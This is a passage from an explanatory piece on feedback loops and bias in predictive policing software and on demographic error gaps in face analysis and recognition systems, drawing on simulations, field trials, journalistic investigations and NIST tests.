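Feedback loops also arise outside policing. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of such cases, and *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) lists the work of Ensign and colleagues as a special case.

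Write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that result from using the model. In each round, developers collect data from D(θ) and choose new settings with the lowest average loss on them. A stable point is a model that this process leaves unchanged. For a smooth loss with a single clear minimum, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable point if

ε < γ/β

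Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the settings change, β limits how much a shift in the data can change the slope of the loss, and γ measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. When the condition holds, each round brings the model closer to the stable point, multiplying the distance by at most εβ/γ.

If the model affects the data too strongly, retraining may never produce a stable forecast. For example, suppose patrols prevent all crime on the streets they visit, and the forecast uses only yesterday's records. The software flags a street, and the patrol keeps it quiet that day. The software then drops the street, crime returns, and the software flags it again.

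Even when retraining settles, the result may be bad. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which a model has one setting, θ, and using it produces the outcome εθ. With β and γ equal to 1 and ε equal to 0.75, the loss in use is −0.25θ². Lower is better, so θ = 0 is the worst possible setting. Each time the developers retrain, they choose the best θ for their latest data, which is 0.75 times the previous one. Starting from 1, θ falls to 0.75, then 0.56, then 0.42, and continues toward zero, so the loss in use gets worse with every round.

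*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data collected there give no reason to change the model. The officer and the urn reach such a point. Once every patrol goes to B, all the discovered crime is in B, so the forecast looks perfect. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that there can be several stable points. When the two areas have equal crime rates and the records contain only discovered crime, any division of patrols tends to reproduce itself, and the division the precinct ends up with depends largely on its early records.

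Developers could instead look for the model with the lowest loss on the data that result from using it. This is harder, because current data usually don't show what would happen under a different model. Finding that model might not help the people in the two areas either. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that a model can achieve a low loss by "steering", which means changing the data to make them easier to predict. For example, sending every officer to B would make the data very easy to predict.

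### Victims who don't call the police

Vendors responded to the early studies by saying that their software used victims' reports instead of arrests, and that patrols deter crime instead of merely uncovering more of it. Akpinar and colleagues tested the first claim with a simulation based on Bogotá, Colombia, where the chamber of commerce regularly asks about 10,000 people whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police.

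In the first half of 2014, the share of residents who had been victims of crime ranged from 5% to 18% across the city's 19 urban districts, and the share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33%. The team generated six years of simulated crimes to match these figures and trained a model like PredPol's only on the crimes that victims would have reported. Each day, the team picked the 50 one-kilometre cells with the highest forecasts as hot spots.

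Patrols had no effect on the data in this simulation, so there was no feedback loop, but the forecasts still put hot spots in the wrong places. Usaquén had the most victims for its population and the lowest reporting rate, and on average it got only 20.4% of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported the crime, got 126.1%. A cell in the Rafael Uribe Uribe district needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model would select it. A simple moving average of past crime made similar mistakes, so the problem was not specific to the aftershock model.

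Dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate only partly corrects for unreported crime. When Akpinar and colleagues tried this, most districts got roughly the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong cells, because a district-wide rate doesn't show where in the district the unreported crimes happened. A full correction would need a representative survey in each of hundreds of small areas.

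A department also can't safely guess which areas report the least crime. In one American study that the team cites, 44% of assaults in which both attacker and victim were Black reached the police, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial combinations. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's records with those of similar areas to find unusual reporting patterns. This could help an auditor decide where to look, but it doesn't estimate how much crime is missing from the records.

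### Hot spots from random crime

A loop can also start without any bias in the original records. *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing* (Chapman, Grylls and colleagues, 2022) simulated crimes scattered at random over a grid of 1,600 cells, so that no cell was more dangerous than another. Police recorded a fixed share of crimes everywhere and a larger share where PredPol's forecast was high. A few cells that had more crime by chance attracted patrols, which then recorded more crime there. This loop was visible by the tenth simulated day, and by day 48 it had separated the cells into heavily policed ones and the rest.

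Chapman and colleagues blame the feedback loop on the choice of model, since PredPol's formula assumes that one crime leads to others nearby. But when they removed the police recording, PredPol correctly treated the random crime as background and no hot spots formed. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) object that this experiment changed the data and not the model, so its result is evidence against blaming the model. The urn supports their objection, because it produces a runaway loop without assuming that one crime leads to another. PredPol's formula may affect how fast a loop develops, but a loop can't form unless patrols add to the records.

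The amount of crime that patrols add to the records matters too. The cells did not separate when police already recorded a large share of crime everywhere and patrols added little. Chapman and colleagues also tried artificial data with the low crime numbers typical of police records in Kent, England. The feedback loop was weaker, but the forecasts poorly matched the true pattern of crime, so the test could not settle whether they were biased.

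### Prediction against ordinary hot-spot maps in Baltimore

Police departments that reject predictive software still have to decide where to send officers, so Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol with ordinary hot-spot maps, using Baltimore's crime records. They ran eight scenarios, each for 300 simulated days from the start of 2019. The scenarios varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes included (all crimes or only aggravated assaults), and the share of crimes that residents reported (40% or none). One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, and two had a 75% chance.

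On average, PredPol did better than the hot-spot maps. Its patrols detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight scenarios, and in six it had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in police presence relative to crime. A hot-spot map based on the past month was usually the least accurate method.

But PredPol's advantage shrank during the simulation. The inequality between individual neighbourhoods grew in all eight scenarios under PredPol, in six under the one-month map, and in three under a map that used a longer history. On the last day, the longer-history map detected the most crime in six scenarios. PredPol's good average may therefore depend on the simulation ending after 300 days, although the team did not run it for longer.

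The direction of the bias depended on which crimes the data included. With aggravated assaults alone, PredPol's patrols tended to shift towards Black neighbourhoods. With all crimes, they shifted towards White neighbourhoods in most scenarios, and most of the places it over-policed most often were White, including Mount Vernon and Canton. Both results come from the same algorithm in the same city, so Lum and Isaac's findings about drug crime in Oakland don't necessarily apply to other crimes and places.

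"Over-policed" here means that a neighbourhood's share of the officers was larger than its share of the recorded crime. Semsar and colleagues treated the city's database as a complete list of crimes, which they acknowledge is false. If past policing had inflated the records for Black neighbourhoods, the simulation would count that inflation as real crime and understate how over-policed those neighbourhoods were.

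### How much patrols add to the records

All these simulations depend on an assumption about what happens to the data when officers patrol a place:

| Simulation | Effect of patrols on the records |
|---|---|
| Lum and Isaac | 20% more recorded crime in targeted cells |
| Ensign and colleagues | Officers discover crime at the true rate, but only where they go |
| Akpinar and colleagues | None |
| Chapman and colleagues | Police record a larger share of crime where the forecast is higher |
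| Semsar and colleagues | Each officer has a 50% chance of detecting a crime |

The researchers chose these effects rather than measuring them in a real department. The true effect probably varies by crime, since a patrol that finds drugs on someone may never see a burglary. It also depends on what officers do when they arrive. In a Pittsburgh field trial that Akpinar and colleagues cite, about 20,000 hot-spot patrols led to only four arrests, so patrols like those would add very little to arrest data.

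As the vendors pointed out in their second answer, none of the simulations let patrols prevent crime. If officers deter burglars, a targeted cell will have fewer incidents, its forecast will fall, and patrols will move elsewhere. Deterrence reduces the number of recorded incidents, while discovery by officers increases it, and researchers cannot tell from a simulation which effect is stronger in a real city. To find out, they would need to know where officers went, which incidents officers discovered themselves, and how much crime a survey of residents found in the same places.

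## What predictive policing did in use

Few police departments have records that could show what predictive policing did in use. When journalists asked dozens of agencies that used PredPol for logs of officers' visits to the predicted places, nearly all refused or said they had none. The most detailed field evidence comes from a trial PredPol's founders helped run, and from millions of the company's predictions that the journalists found on an unsecured server.

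### The Los Angeles and Kent trials

*Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared the aftershock method with the crime analysts who normally told officers where to patrol, in two police divisions in Kent, England, and three in Los Angeles. Each day the algorithm and an analyst separately predicted where crime would occur by marking boxes 150 metres square, usually 20 per 12-hour shift.

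To measure accuracy, the team counted the crimes that fell inside boxes officers had not been given. They also checked how well a simple map of the past week's crime would have done. The table gives the share of crimes each method predicted.

| Method | Maidstone, Kent | Sevenoaks, Kent | Southwest, Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 9.8% | 6.8% | 4.7% |
| Analyst | 6.8% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
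| One-week hot-spot map | 6.2% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Random boxes | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The algorithm beat the analysts everywhere, and the analysts did about as well as the one-week map. But the algorithm used a year of records, so a one-year map would have been a fairer comparison. In the Baltimore simulation, a map that used a longer history often did better than PredPol by the end.

The trial in Los Angeles also tested whether the forecasts reduced burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. A random draw each day decided whether officers in a division got the algorithm's map or the analyst's. The maps looked the same, and officers did not know there were two kinds. Commanders encouraged them to spend their spare time in the boxes on the maps. The three divisions together provided 510 days of data between November 2011 and January 2013.

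On algorithm days, crime was lower when officers spent longer in the boxes. Mohler and colleagues calculate that the average patrol time led to 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, a fall of 7.4% compared with no patrols in the boxes. The estimated fall on analyst days was about half as large and not statistically significant.

The 7.4% figure is weaker evidence than a randomized result would usually be, because the trial randomized which map officers got, not how long they patrolled. Officers probably had less spare time to patrol on high-crime days, which could produce the same pattern even if patrols prevented no crime. Comparing crime on algorithm days and analyst days avoids this problem and shows almost no difference. The Foothill division had 346 of the target crimes on 62 algorithm days and 347 on 62 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 a day with the algorithm and 8.9 with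 the analyst.

The trial also offers weak evidence on whether patrols increase recorded crime. In Southwest, 4.7% of crimes fell inside the algorithm's boxes on days when officers didn't have its map, and 3.9% on days when they did. Patrols may therefore deter more burglaries and car crimes than they uncover. But the difference is only 46 crimes against 38, so it could easily be chance.

The algorithm kept choosing the same places. On average, 97% of its boxes in Southwest were unchanged the next day and 62% were unchanged after 30 days, compared with 27% and 3% for the analyst. The repetition could simply mean that some blocks have more crime year after year.

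Mohler and Brantingham, who both worked on the trial, co-founded PredPol. Five of the seven authors held stock in the company, and the other two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran a separate randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, of a model the police department had built itself. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026), the Shreveport trial found no meaningful drop in property crime. That could mean the forecasts didn't help, the trial was too small, or some police units didn't carry out the plan.

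### Arrests on algorithm days and analyst days

The Los Angeles trial also produced the main field evidence on race. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared the arrests officers made on the two kinds of day. Brantingham and Mohler were directors of PredPol at the time.

The proportions of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, and total arrests were about the same. Inside the boxes, officers made roughly twice as many arrests on algorithm days, which the researchers attribute to higher crime in the algorithm's boxes. Arrests per 100 crimes in the algorithm's and analyst's boxes, respectively, were 5.6 and 7.0 in North Hollywood, 10.7 and 10.3 in Southwest, and 8.5 and 14.9 in Foothill.

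This is reasonable evidence that switching maps for a day did not change the racial mix of arrests much, but it does not test the long-run feedback loop of the urn model. Officers alternated between the two maps in the same streets, and the algorithm and the analysts used the same crime records. If patrols on an algorithm day added incidents to those records, the analysts would see them the next morning. Any drift would affect both kinds of day, so comparing them would not reveal it. A proper test would give some districts the software and others an ordinary map for several years, then compare the results with a survey of victims.

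The baseline is also a problem, because if the analysts were already sending officers to the wrong places, an algorithm that made the same mistake would look unbiased. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the arrests were biased to begin with, and they had no data on stops and searches that didn't end in arrest. They also say that pessimism "may be warranted" if a department trains the software on arrests or on crimes where officers have more discretion.

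### Where 5.9 million predictions fell

The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), a joint investigation with Gizmodo, found that four agencies had used PredPol to predict drug crime. The company had responded to Lum and Isaac's Oakland study by saying that it didn't predict drug crime. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said that the company advised clients against predicting drug crime but left the decision to them.

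The investigation covered 5.9 million predictions for 38 police agencies between 2018 and 2021. Gizmodo's *How We Determined Predictive Policing Software Disproportionately Targeted Low-Income, Black, and Latino* (2021) explains the method. The journalists matched each prediction to a census area of about 600 to 3,000 people, then compared the areas with the most and fewest predictions to the whole jurisdiction.

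In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, Black or Latino residents made up a larger share of the most-targeted areas than of the population as a whole. In 28, White residents were over-represented in the least-targeted areas. In 27, poorer households were over-represented in the most-targeted areas. One area of 1,810 residents in Jacksonville, Texas, received 12,187 predictions in nearly two years. PredPol said the Jacksonville police had set up too many daily shifts, which produced repeat predictions.

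MacDonald called the data "incomplete" and "erroneous", though the journalists had already removed predictions made outside the contract dates. He also said the software followed reported crime and so directed officers to the neighbourhoods where people were most at risk.

The journalist Jesse Singal called the investigation misleading in *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims* (2022). Unequal forecasts across neighbourhoods are not proof of error, because poorer areas may have more crime. The investigation did not test the forecasts' accuracy or compare them with a survey of victims. But MacDonald's defence relies on crime reports, and The Markup cites federal figures showing that White victims of violence are less likely to report it than Black or Latino victims. Reported crime could therefore exaggerate the true difference between neighbourhoods, though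 nobody has measured by how much.

The effect on policing is also unclear. In the 11 jurisdictions that supplied arrest records, the most-targeted areas had high arrest rates, but the rates were no higher on days when PredPol predicted a crime there. Officers may have been going to these areas anyway.

In a 2018 paper, PredPol's founders estimated that its algorithm would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as White residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. They designed a version that spread patrols more evenly. It matched later crime reports less well, although they thought it might still be more accurate than human predictions. The company did not adopt this version, which MacDonald said would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

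His objection may be right, but the accuracy test can't show it, because the test measured both versions against reported crime. The fairer version would have limited how unevenly the software distributed patrols, but it would not have corrected the objective or added any information about unreported crime. HunchLab, a competitor, similarly evened out the number of predictions across neighbourhoods.

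### How often the boxes were right in Plainfield

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. Two years later, The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* checked the company's forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, against the city's crime reports. Of 23,631 predictions made between February and December 2018, fewer than 100 (under 0.5%) matched a reported crime in type, place and shift.

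The journalists used only boxes that no officer had visited. If an officer visits a box and no crime follows, the forecast may have been wrong, or the officer may have deterred the crime. Plainfield was the only city that supplied enough data to separate visited boxes from the rest. The exclusion removed only 129 of the 23,760 predicted boxes there, and police officials said that even those visits were coincidences.

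A success rate below 0.5% sounds terrible, but it means little without knowing how well random guesses would do. The Markup judged the software "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map" without calculating a rate for the darts. A rough calculation for robbery and aggravated assault is possible, given that Plainfield covers about six square miles:

1. The journalists allowed for errors in the addresses by using boxes 600 feet square. About 465 of these would cover the city.
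2. Plainfield had 139 reported robberies and aggravated assaults in 297 days, or about 0.22 per shift of 11 hours and 15 minutes.
3. A random box would therefore contain one of these crimes in about 0.22 / 465 = 0.05% of shifts.

Of the software's 5,722 predictions for robbery and assault, 32 were correct, or 0.56%, more than ten times the random rate. About 0.1% of its burglary predictions were correct, compared with roughly 0.04% for random boxes. So the remark about darts is fairly accurate for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault.

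Almost any such forecast is wrong most of the time because the boxes are small and the shifts are short. In a test in the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the algorithm placed 40 boxes a day for 117 days while officers did not have its map. The boxes contained 46 crimes, about one per 100 boxes, and the algorithm still did better than the method it was compared with.

The Markup did not test an ordinary hot-spot map, which would be a more useful comparison. In Southwest, the one-week map captured about three times as much crime as random boxes, and the algorithm captured nearly five times as much. A simple map would probably have beaten chance in Plainfield too, but it is unknown whether it would have matched the software.

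The city paid $20,500 for the first year of the software. Captain David Guarino told The Markup that he didn't believe the department had used it much, "if at all", and that the department dropped it for that reason.

### Chicago's list of people

Some police departments have tried to predict which people, rather than which places, will be involved in crime. Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which began in 2012, estimated a person's risk of becoming a "party to violence". The term included both shooting someone and being shot, so a person with a high score could be a likely shooter or someone who needed protection. Later versions estimated this risk over the following 18 months.

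*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) is RAND's evaluation of the 2013 pilot. The first model used records of who had been arrested together to pick 426 people. Police headquarters sent their names to district commanders, who decided what to do. The researchers compared the people on the list with similar people who were not on it.

Being on the list made no difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed, and the city's homicide trend did not change either. But people on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers used the list to find suspects for unsolved cases. Later versions used arrests for violence as an input, so this could have raised a person's score without any change in their behaviour.

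Even a good model would have produced many false positives. The researchers note that someone at "very high risk" of homicide might have a risk of only 1% a year. At that rate, about four people on a list of 426 would be involved in a homicide within the year.

By July 2018 the list had grown to 399,412 people. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) explains that everyone arrested in a four-year period, even for a minor offence, got a score. Although the system was meant partly to find future victims, it left out the many people who had been shot but never arrested, because the police had no identification number for them.

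The scores counted arrests that never led to a conviction. A high score could lead to a warning visit from the police, and prosecutors might then charge the person more harshly after another arrest. The police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. One commander thought about 95% of the people on the list were gang members or associates, but the department had confirmed only 16.3% as members in its own data.

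In 2019 the police replaced the list with a version that no longer used drug arrests or gang membership but still predicted the same outcome, and they shut that version down in November. They had announced the decision in August, five months before the Chicago Office of Inspector General published its advisory, although R Street attributes the closure to the inspector general's criticisms. The federal grant ended in September, and the department had no plan for running the model without the university that built it. The inspector general recommended that any successor treat arrests that led to convictions differently from those that didn't. That would have improved the inputs, but a future model would also need to separate likely victims from likely offenders.

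### The case for forecasting crime

Defenders of predictive policing start from the fact that crime is concentrated in a small number of places. The Markup cites a Seattle study in which half of all reported incidents over 14 years occurred on 4.5% of the city's blocks. If a department with few officers spread them evenly across a city, the people on those blocks would have less protection.

They also argue that the alternative to an algorithm is an officer's judgement, which can be biased too. Elizabeth Joh, speaking in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), said evaluators should compare these tools with the discretion police would otherwise use. Human analysts made plenty of mistakes in the Los Angeles and Kent trials. Depending on the division, between 8% and 19% of the boxes they chose were in places with no crime during the entire trial.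 An algorithm also leaves a record that officers' hunches don't, which allowed journalists to examine 5.9 million predictions.

These are good reasons to use data, but they don't show that a department needs to buy a forecast. If crime stays on the same few blocks, officers probably know where they are. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote that many officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience. A forecast trained on police records can also inherit the biases of the officers who wrote those records.

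### Withdrawn instead of repaired

The Los Angeles police department dropped PredPol, which the city had helped to develop, after audits, protests and budget cuts. In March 2019 the department's inspector general reported that the available data were inadequate for measuring the effect of specific programmes on crime, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*. That year the department stopped compiling its list of likely offenders, and in October it announced changes to PredPol, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD changing controversial program that uses data* (2019). It stopped using the software in 2020 and said the reason was money.

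Auditors examined whether the programme reduced crime, which is closer to the intended goal than whether it predicted police records. But the department couldn't tell, and it never replaced recorded crime with a better measure. Other agencies, including Milpitas and Tracy in California, stopped using the software because they found it impractical or disappointing. By late 2021, only 15 of the 38 agencies in the Markup investigation were still customers.

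Geolitica, formerly PredPol, closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, best known for its gunshot detectors, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved Geolitica's customers to its own patrol product. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought Geolitica's prediction code. But it already owned HunchLab, another crime forecasting system, so forecasting continued.

Legal bans have also removed systems without repairing them. Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol was founded, became the first American city to ban predictive policing in 2020. In Florida, the Pasco County sheriff's office sent deputies on repeated visits to people whom an algorithm had marked as likely offenders, some of them children. Four residents sued. The R Street Institute reports that in 2024 the office agreed to pay them $105,000, admitted violating residents' constitutional rights and accepted a permanent ban on similar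 programmes, which is binding, unlike an auditor's recommendation.

Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Police can still use software to support a human assessment based on facts about a crime. The ban does not generally cover forecasts about places, so a European police force could still use a system like PredPol.

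### Newer systems

Police are still adopting predictive tools, often as part of larger data products. In November 2025 the Associated Press reported that the US Border Patrol was using licence-plate cameras and an algorithm to flag drivers whose routes looked suspicious. Local police then stopped some of them, often for a minor traffic violation. If officers mostly search drivers whom the algorithm has flagged, the records will contain little information about smuggling on other routes. Random checks of some unflagged cars would provide it, but would mean stopping people without any suspicion.

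In August 2025 the British government announced plans for an AI crime map of England and Wales by 2030. The map was to combine data from police, councils and social services to predict where crimes such as knife attacks were most likely. Council and social services records could reveal some crimes that victims never report to the police. They could also introduce new gaps, since social services know most about the families they already visit.

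R Street's July 2026 review puts predictive policing in its "adopt with caution" category. It cites a 2024 review that screened 161 studies of place-based prediction and found only six that met the strongest standard of evidence. R Street recommends independent tests and bias audits, and favours methods that people can inspect. One is risk terrain modelling, which identifies features of a place that tend to attract crime, such as vacant buildings or bus stops.

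Newark, New Jersey, used this method to study aggravated assaults and found that many happened around vacant lots. According to The Markup, a housing organisation used the results to choose sites for affordable homes, and community groups turned some city-owned lots into well-lit green spaces. Homes, lights and parks don't generate crime records as patrols do, so they are much less likely to feed the model's mistakes back into its data.

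## Face analysis software that passed its benchmarks and failed darker-skinned women

Predictive policing was hard to correct partly because nobody had a complete record of crime to compare it with. Mistakes in face analysis software are much easier to find, because developers can test it on photographs for which the right answer is known. They compare products using shared sets of these photographs, called benchmarks. But a benchmark score only measures how well a product works on the people in the photographs. In several well-known benchmarks from before 2018, most of those people had lighter skin, so a product could score well and still fail often on darker-skinned women.

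### How an average hides a group's errors

Face classification software sorts faces into categories such as male and female. It calculates a score, such as how likely a face is to be male, and compares it with a threshold. Identifying the person is a separate task, called face recognition.

Developers often report a single number, the share of benchmark faces that the software gets right. The intended goal is a product that works for everyone whose face it processes, so this average is a proxy. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 faces, 100 of them from one group, and a product is 95% accurate overall:

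1. The product makes 50 mistakes in total.
2. If it is only 65% accurate for the group of 100, it makes 35 of its mistakes there.
3. The other 15 mistakes are spread over 900 people, for whom it is 98.3% accurate.

People in the smaller group are 21 times as likely to get a wrong result, but the 95% figure doesn't show this. The average also gives developers little reason to fix the problem, because improving accuracy by one percentage point for the 900 raises the overall score by 0.9 points, while the same improvement for the 100 raises it by only 0.1 points.

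### Members of parliament as a test

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female. The results describe the products as they were in April and May 2017.

The researchers first checked two existing benchmarks, IJB-A (released by the US government in 2015) and Adience (2014), and found that both consisted mainly of people with lighter skin. They then built a more balanced set from the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and their populations were near opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point medical scale. The three lightest types counted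 as lighter and the other three as darker.

| Benchmark | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-A | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% |
| Adience | 7.4% | 6.4% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Parliamentarians | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |

All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. The next table gives the share of each group that they classified wrongly.

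| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Looking at sex or skin type alone would have understated the problem. IBM's product misclassified 20.3% of all women and 22.4% of all darker-skinned people, but 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

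A benchmark's average accuracy depends heavily on the mix of people in it. If IBM's product had kept its error rate for each group on a benchmark with IJB-A's mix, its overall accuracy would have been about 95% instead of 87.9%, but it would still have misclassified more than a third of the darker-skinned women. None of the three companies gave results on existing benchmarks for this task in its documentation, so customers had no accuracy figures to check.

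Buolamwini and Gebru found the same pattern when they looked separately at South Africa, whose parliament had good, consistent photographs and members with a wide range of skin types. They checked this because the European parliaments' photographs tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. Among the South African members, Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else.

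The study could not establish the cause, since the companies did not disclose their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin colour may not be the whole explanation, because darker-skinned women may also have had face shapes, or ways of presenting themselves as women, that were rare in the training photographs. The audit also kept the products' objective of sorting everyone into male or female, which the researchers acknowledge does not capture the complexities of gender or address transgender identities.

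### What happened after the companies were named

All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. Raji and Buolamwini tested the new versions on the same photographs in August 2018 (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, depending on the company. Microsoft's rate had started at 20.8%, so the largest fall, from about 35% to about 4%, must have been at IBM or Face++. Overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points.

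Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not covered. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, though their overall error rates were only 8.7% and 6.6%. Both companies could have read the 2018 results and tested their own products. The comparison suggests that naming a company matters, but it was not an experiment and covers only five firms. Nobody had measured Amazon's or Kairos's product in 2017, so their errors may have been falling too.

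The repeat test also used photographs that anyone could download. A company could have tuned its product to those 1,270 faces without improving it as much for other people, which would be a case of Goodhart's law. New photographs would have been a stronger test.

Amazon rejected the findings. Matt Wood, who managed artificial intelligence at its cloud computing division, argued in January 2019 that tests of face classification do not measure how well a product recognises people, and that the researchers had tested an old version. Buolamwini replied that Amazon sold the classification product too, and that bias in one face product was a reason to check the others.

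Amazon was right that face analysis and face recognition are different tasks. In its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of face recognition, lists confusion between the two among the faults of news coverage. But that doesn't excuse an error rate of 31% on a task the product was sold to do. Whether recognition software had similar gaps was a separate question, which NIST answered later in 2019.

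This audit was probably effective because it produced a simple number that customers and journalists could understand, and attached it to named companies with reputations to protect. It probably also helped that the fault was fairly easy to fix. The hospital score needed a new label, but these companies could keep the same label and improve their products with more varied photographs, without giving up anything they were selling. Other audits may not have these advantages, and in *Actionable Auditing Revisited* (2023) Raji and Buolamwini wrote that researchers still struggled to understand the real-world impact of audits.

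### From classifying faces to matching them

Face recognition software gives a pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. A one-to-one comparison can unlock a phone, while a one-to-many search compares one face with a whole database. Besides false positives, the software can produce false negatives, which are true matches it misses.

In December 2019 NIST published a report on how these errors differ between groups. It covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*. False negative rates often differed by less than a factor of 3, but false positive rates differed by factors of 10 to more than 100. Many algorithms produced more false positives for African and East Asian people than for Eastern Europeans, and more for women than for men.

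These two kinds of error have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that poor photography, such as underexposing dark skin, can cause false negatives. False positives can differ between groups even when the pictures are excellent. If an algorithm tends to give higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from one group, more of those pairs will pass a threshold shared by all groups. This can happen when the training photographs include too few people from that group. The 2019 results fit this explanation, although NIST had not studied the cause. Some algorithms developed in Asia had no gap between Asian and white faces.

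Buolamwini called the report "a comprehensive rebuttal" to vendors who said bias was not a problem. The industry drew a different conclusion. *The Critics Were Wrong*, from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, pointed out that five of the 17 most accurate one-to-one algorithms had false negative rates below 1% in every group. *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, from the Bipartisan Policy Center, notes that the most accurate search algorithms had "undetectable" differences in false positives between groups. NIST accepts any algorithm a developer submits, including early prototypes that may never go on sale, so the worst results may not describe what customers buy.

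The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* also argued that a large ratio between error rates can hide how low the rates are. In one of its examples, the false match rate was 0.1% for Black women, 0.025% for Black men and 0.01% for white men. The highest rate is ten times the lowest, but it is still only one false match in 1,000 comparisons.

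That is a reasonable defence of software that unlocks phones, but not of software that searches databases. If a search makes N separate comparisons, each with false match rate f, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − (1 − f)^N

Based on the association's own figures, a search of a database of only 1,000 people would produce a false match for 63% of Black women, 22% of Black men and 9.5% of white men, if everyone in the database belonged to the same group as the person in the photograph and that person was not in it. A sensible operator would use a stricter threshold for searches, which would lower all three figures but not necessarily close the gap between them. This calculation doesn't apply to some newer search algorithms, which don't make separate comparisons.

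### How far the gaps have narrowed

Face recognition has become much more accurate since then. Patrick Grother, who works on NIST's tests, said in a June 2026 talk that a recent leading algorithm should always find a person in a database if the photographs are good enough and not too old. But *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) still lists demographic differences, twins and deliberate attacks as caveats.

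According to NIST's December 2025 guide to its results, some developers have addressed demographic differences in error rates since 2019, but the error rates of leading algorithms still generally vary between groups. False positives tend to be more common for Asian and African people, women, and the very young and old, with exceptions. False negative rates vary much less.

The guide describes a test in which algorithms search a database of about 350,000 people from eight groups (women and men from four regions). NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who were not in the database gave a false match. In one example the guide highlights, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, or roughly 40% of searches. In another, the rate for West African women was about 19 times as high. In the best example, no group's rate was more than three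 times that of East European women.

The makeup of the database affects these gaps. It had about 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women, and each extra person is another chance of a false match. Adjusting for this reduces the 200-fold gap to about 60-fold. The database had fewer West African women than East European women, so the same adjustment raises the West African women's 19-fold gap to about 50-fold. These adjustments assume that false matches happen only within a group, which is roughly true in this test.

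Age can widen the gaps. In one-to-one results that Grother showed, an algorithm from March 2023 wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, but 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. Newer algorithms may do better, but customers don't always update their software. Ashok Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the most recent one-to-one results still show "persistent" disparities.

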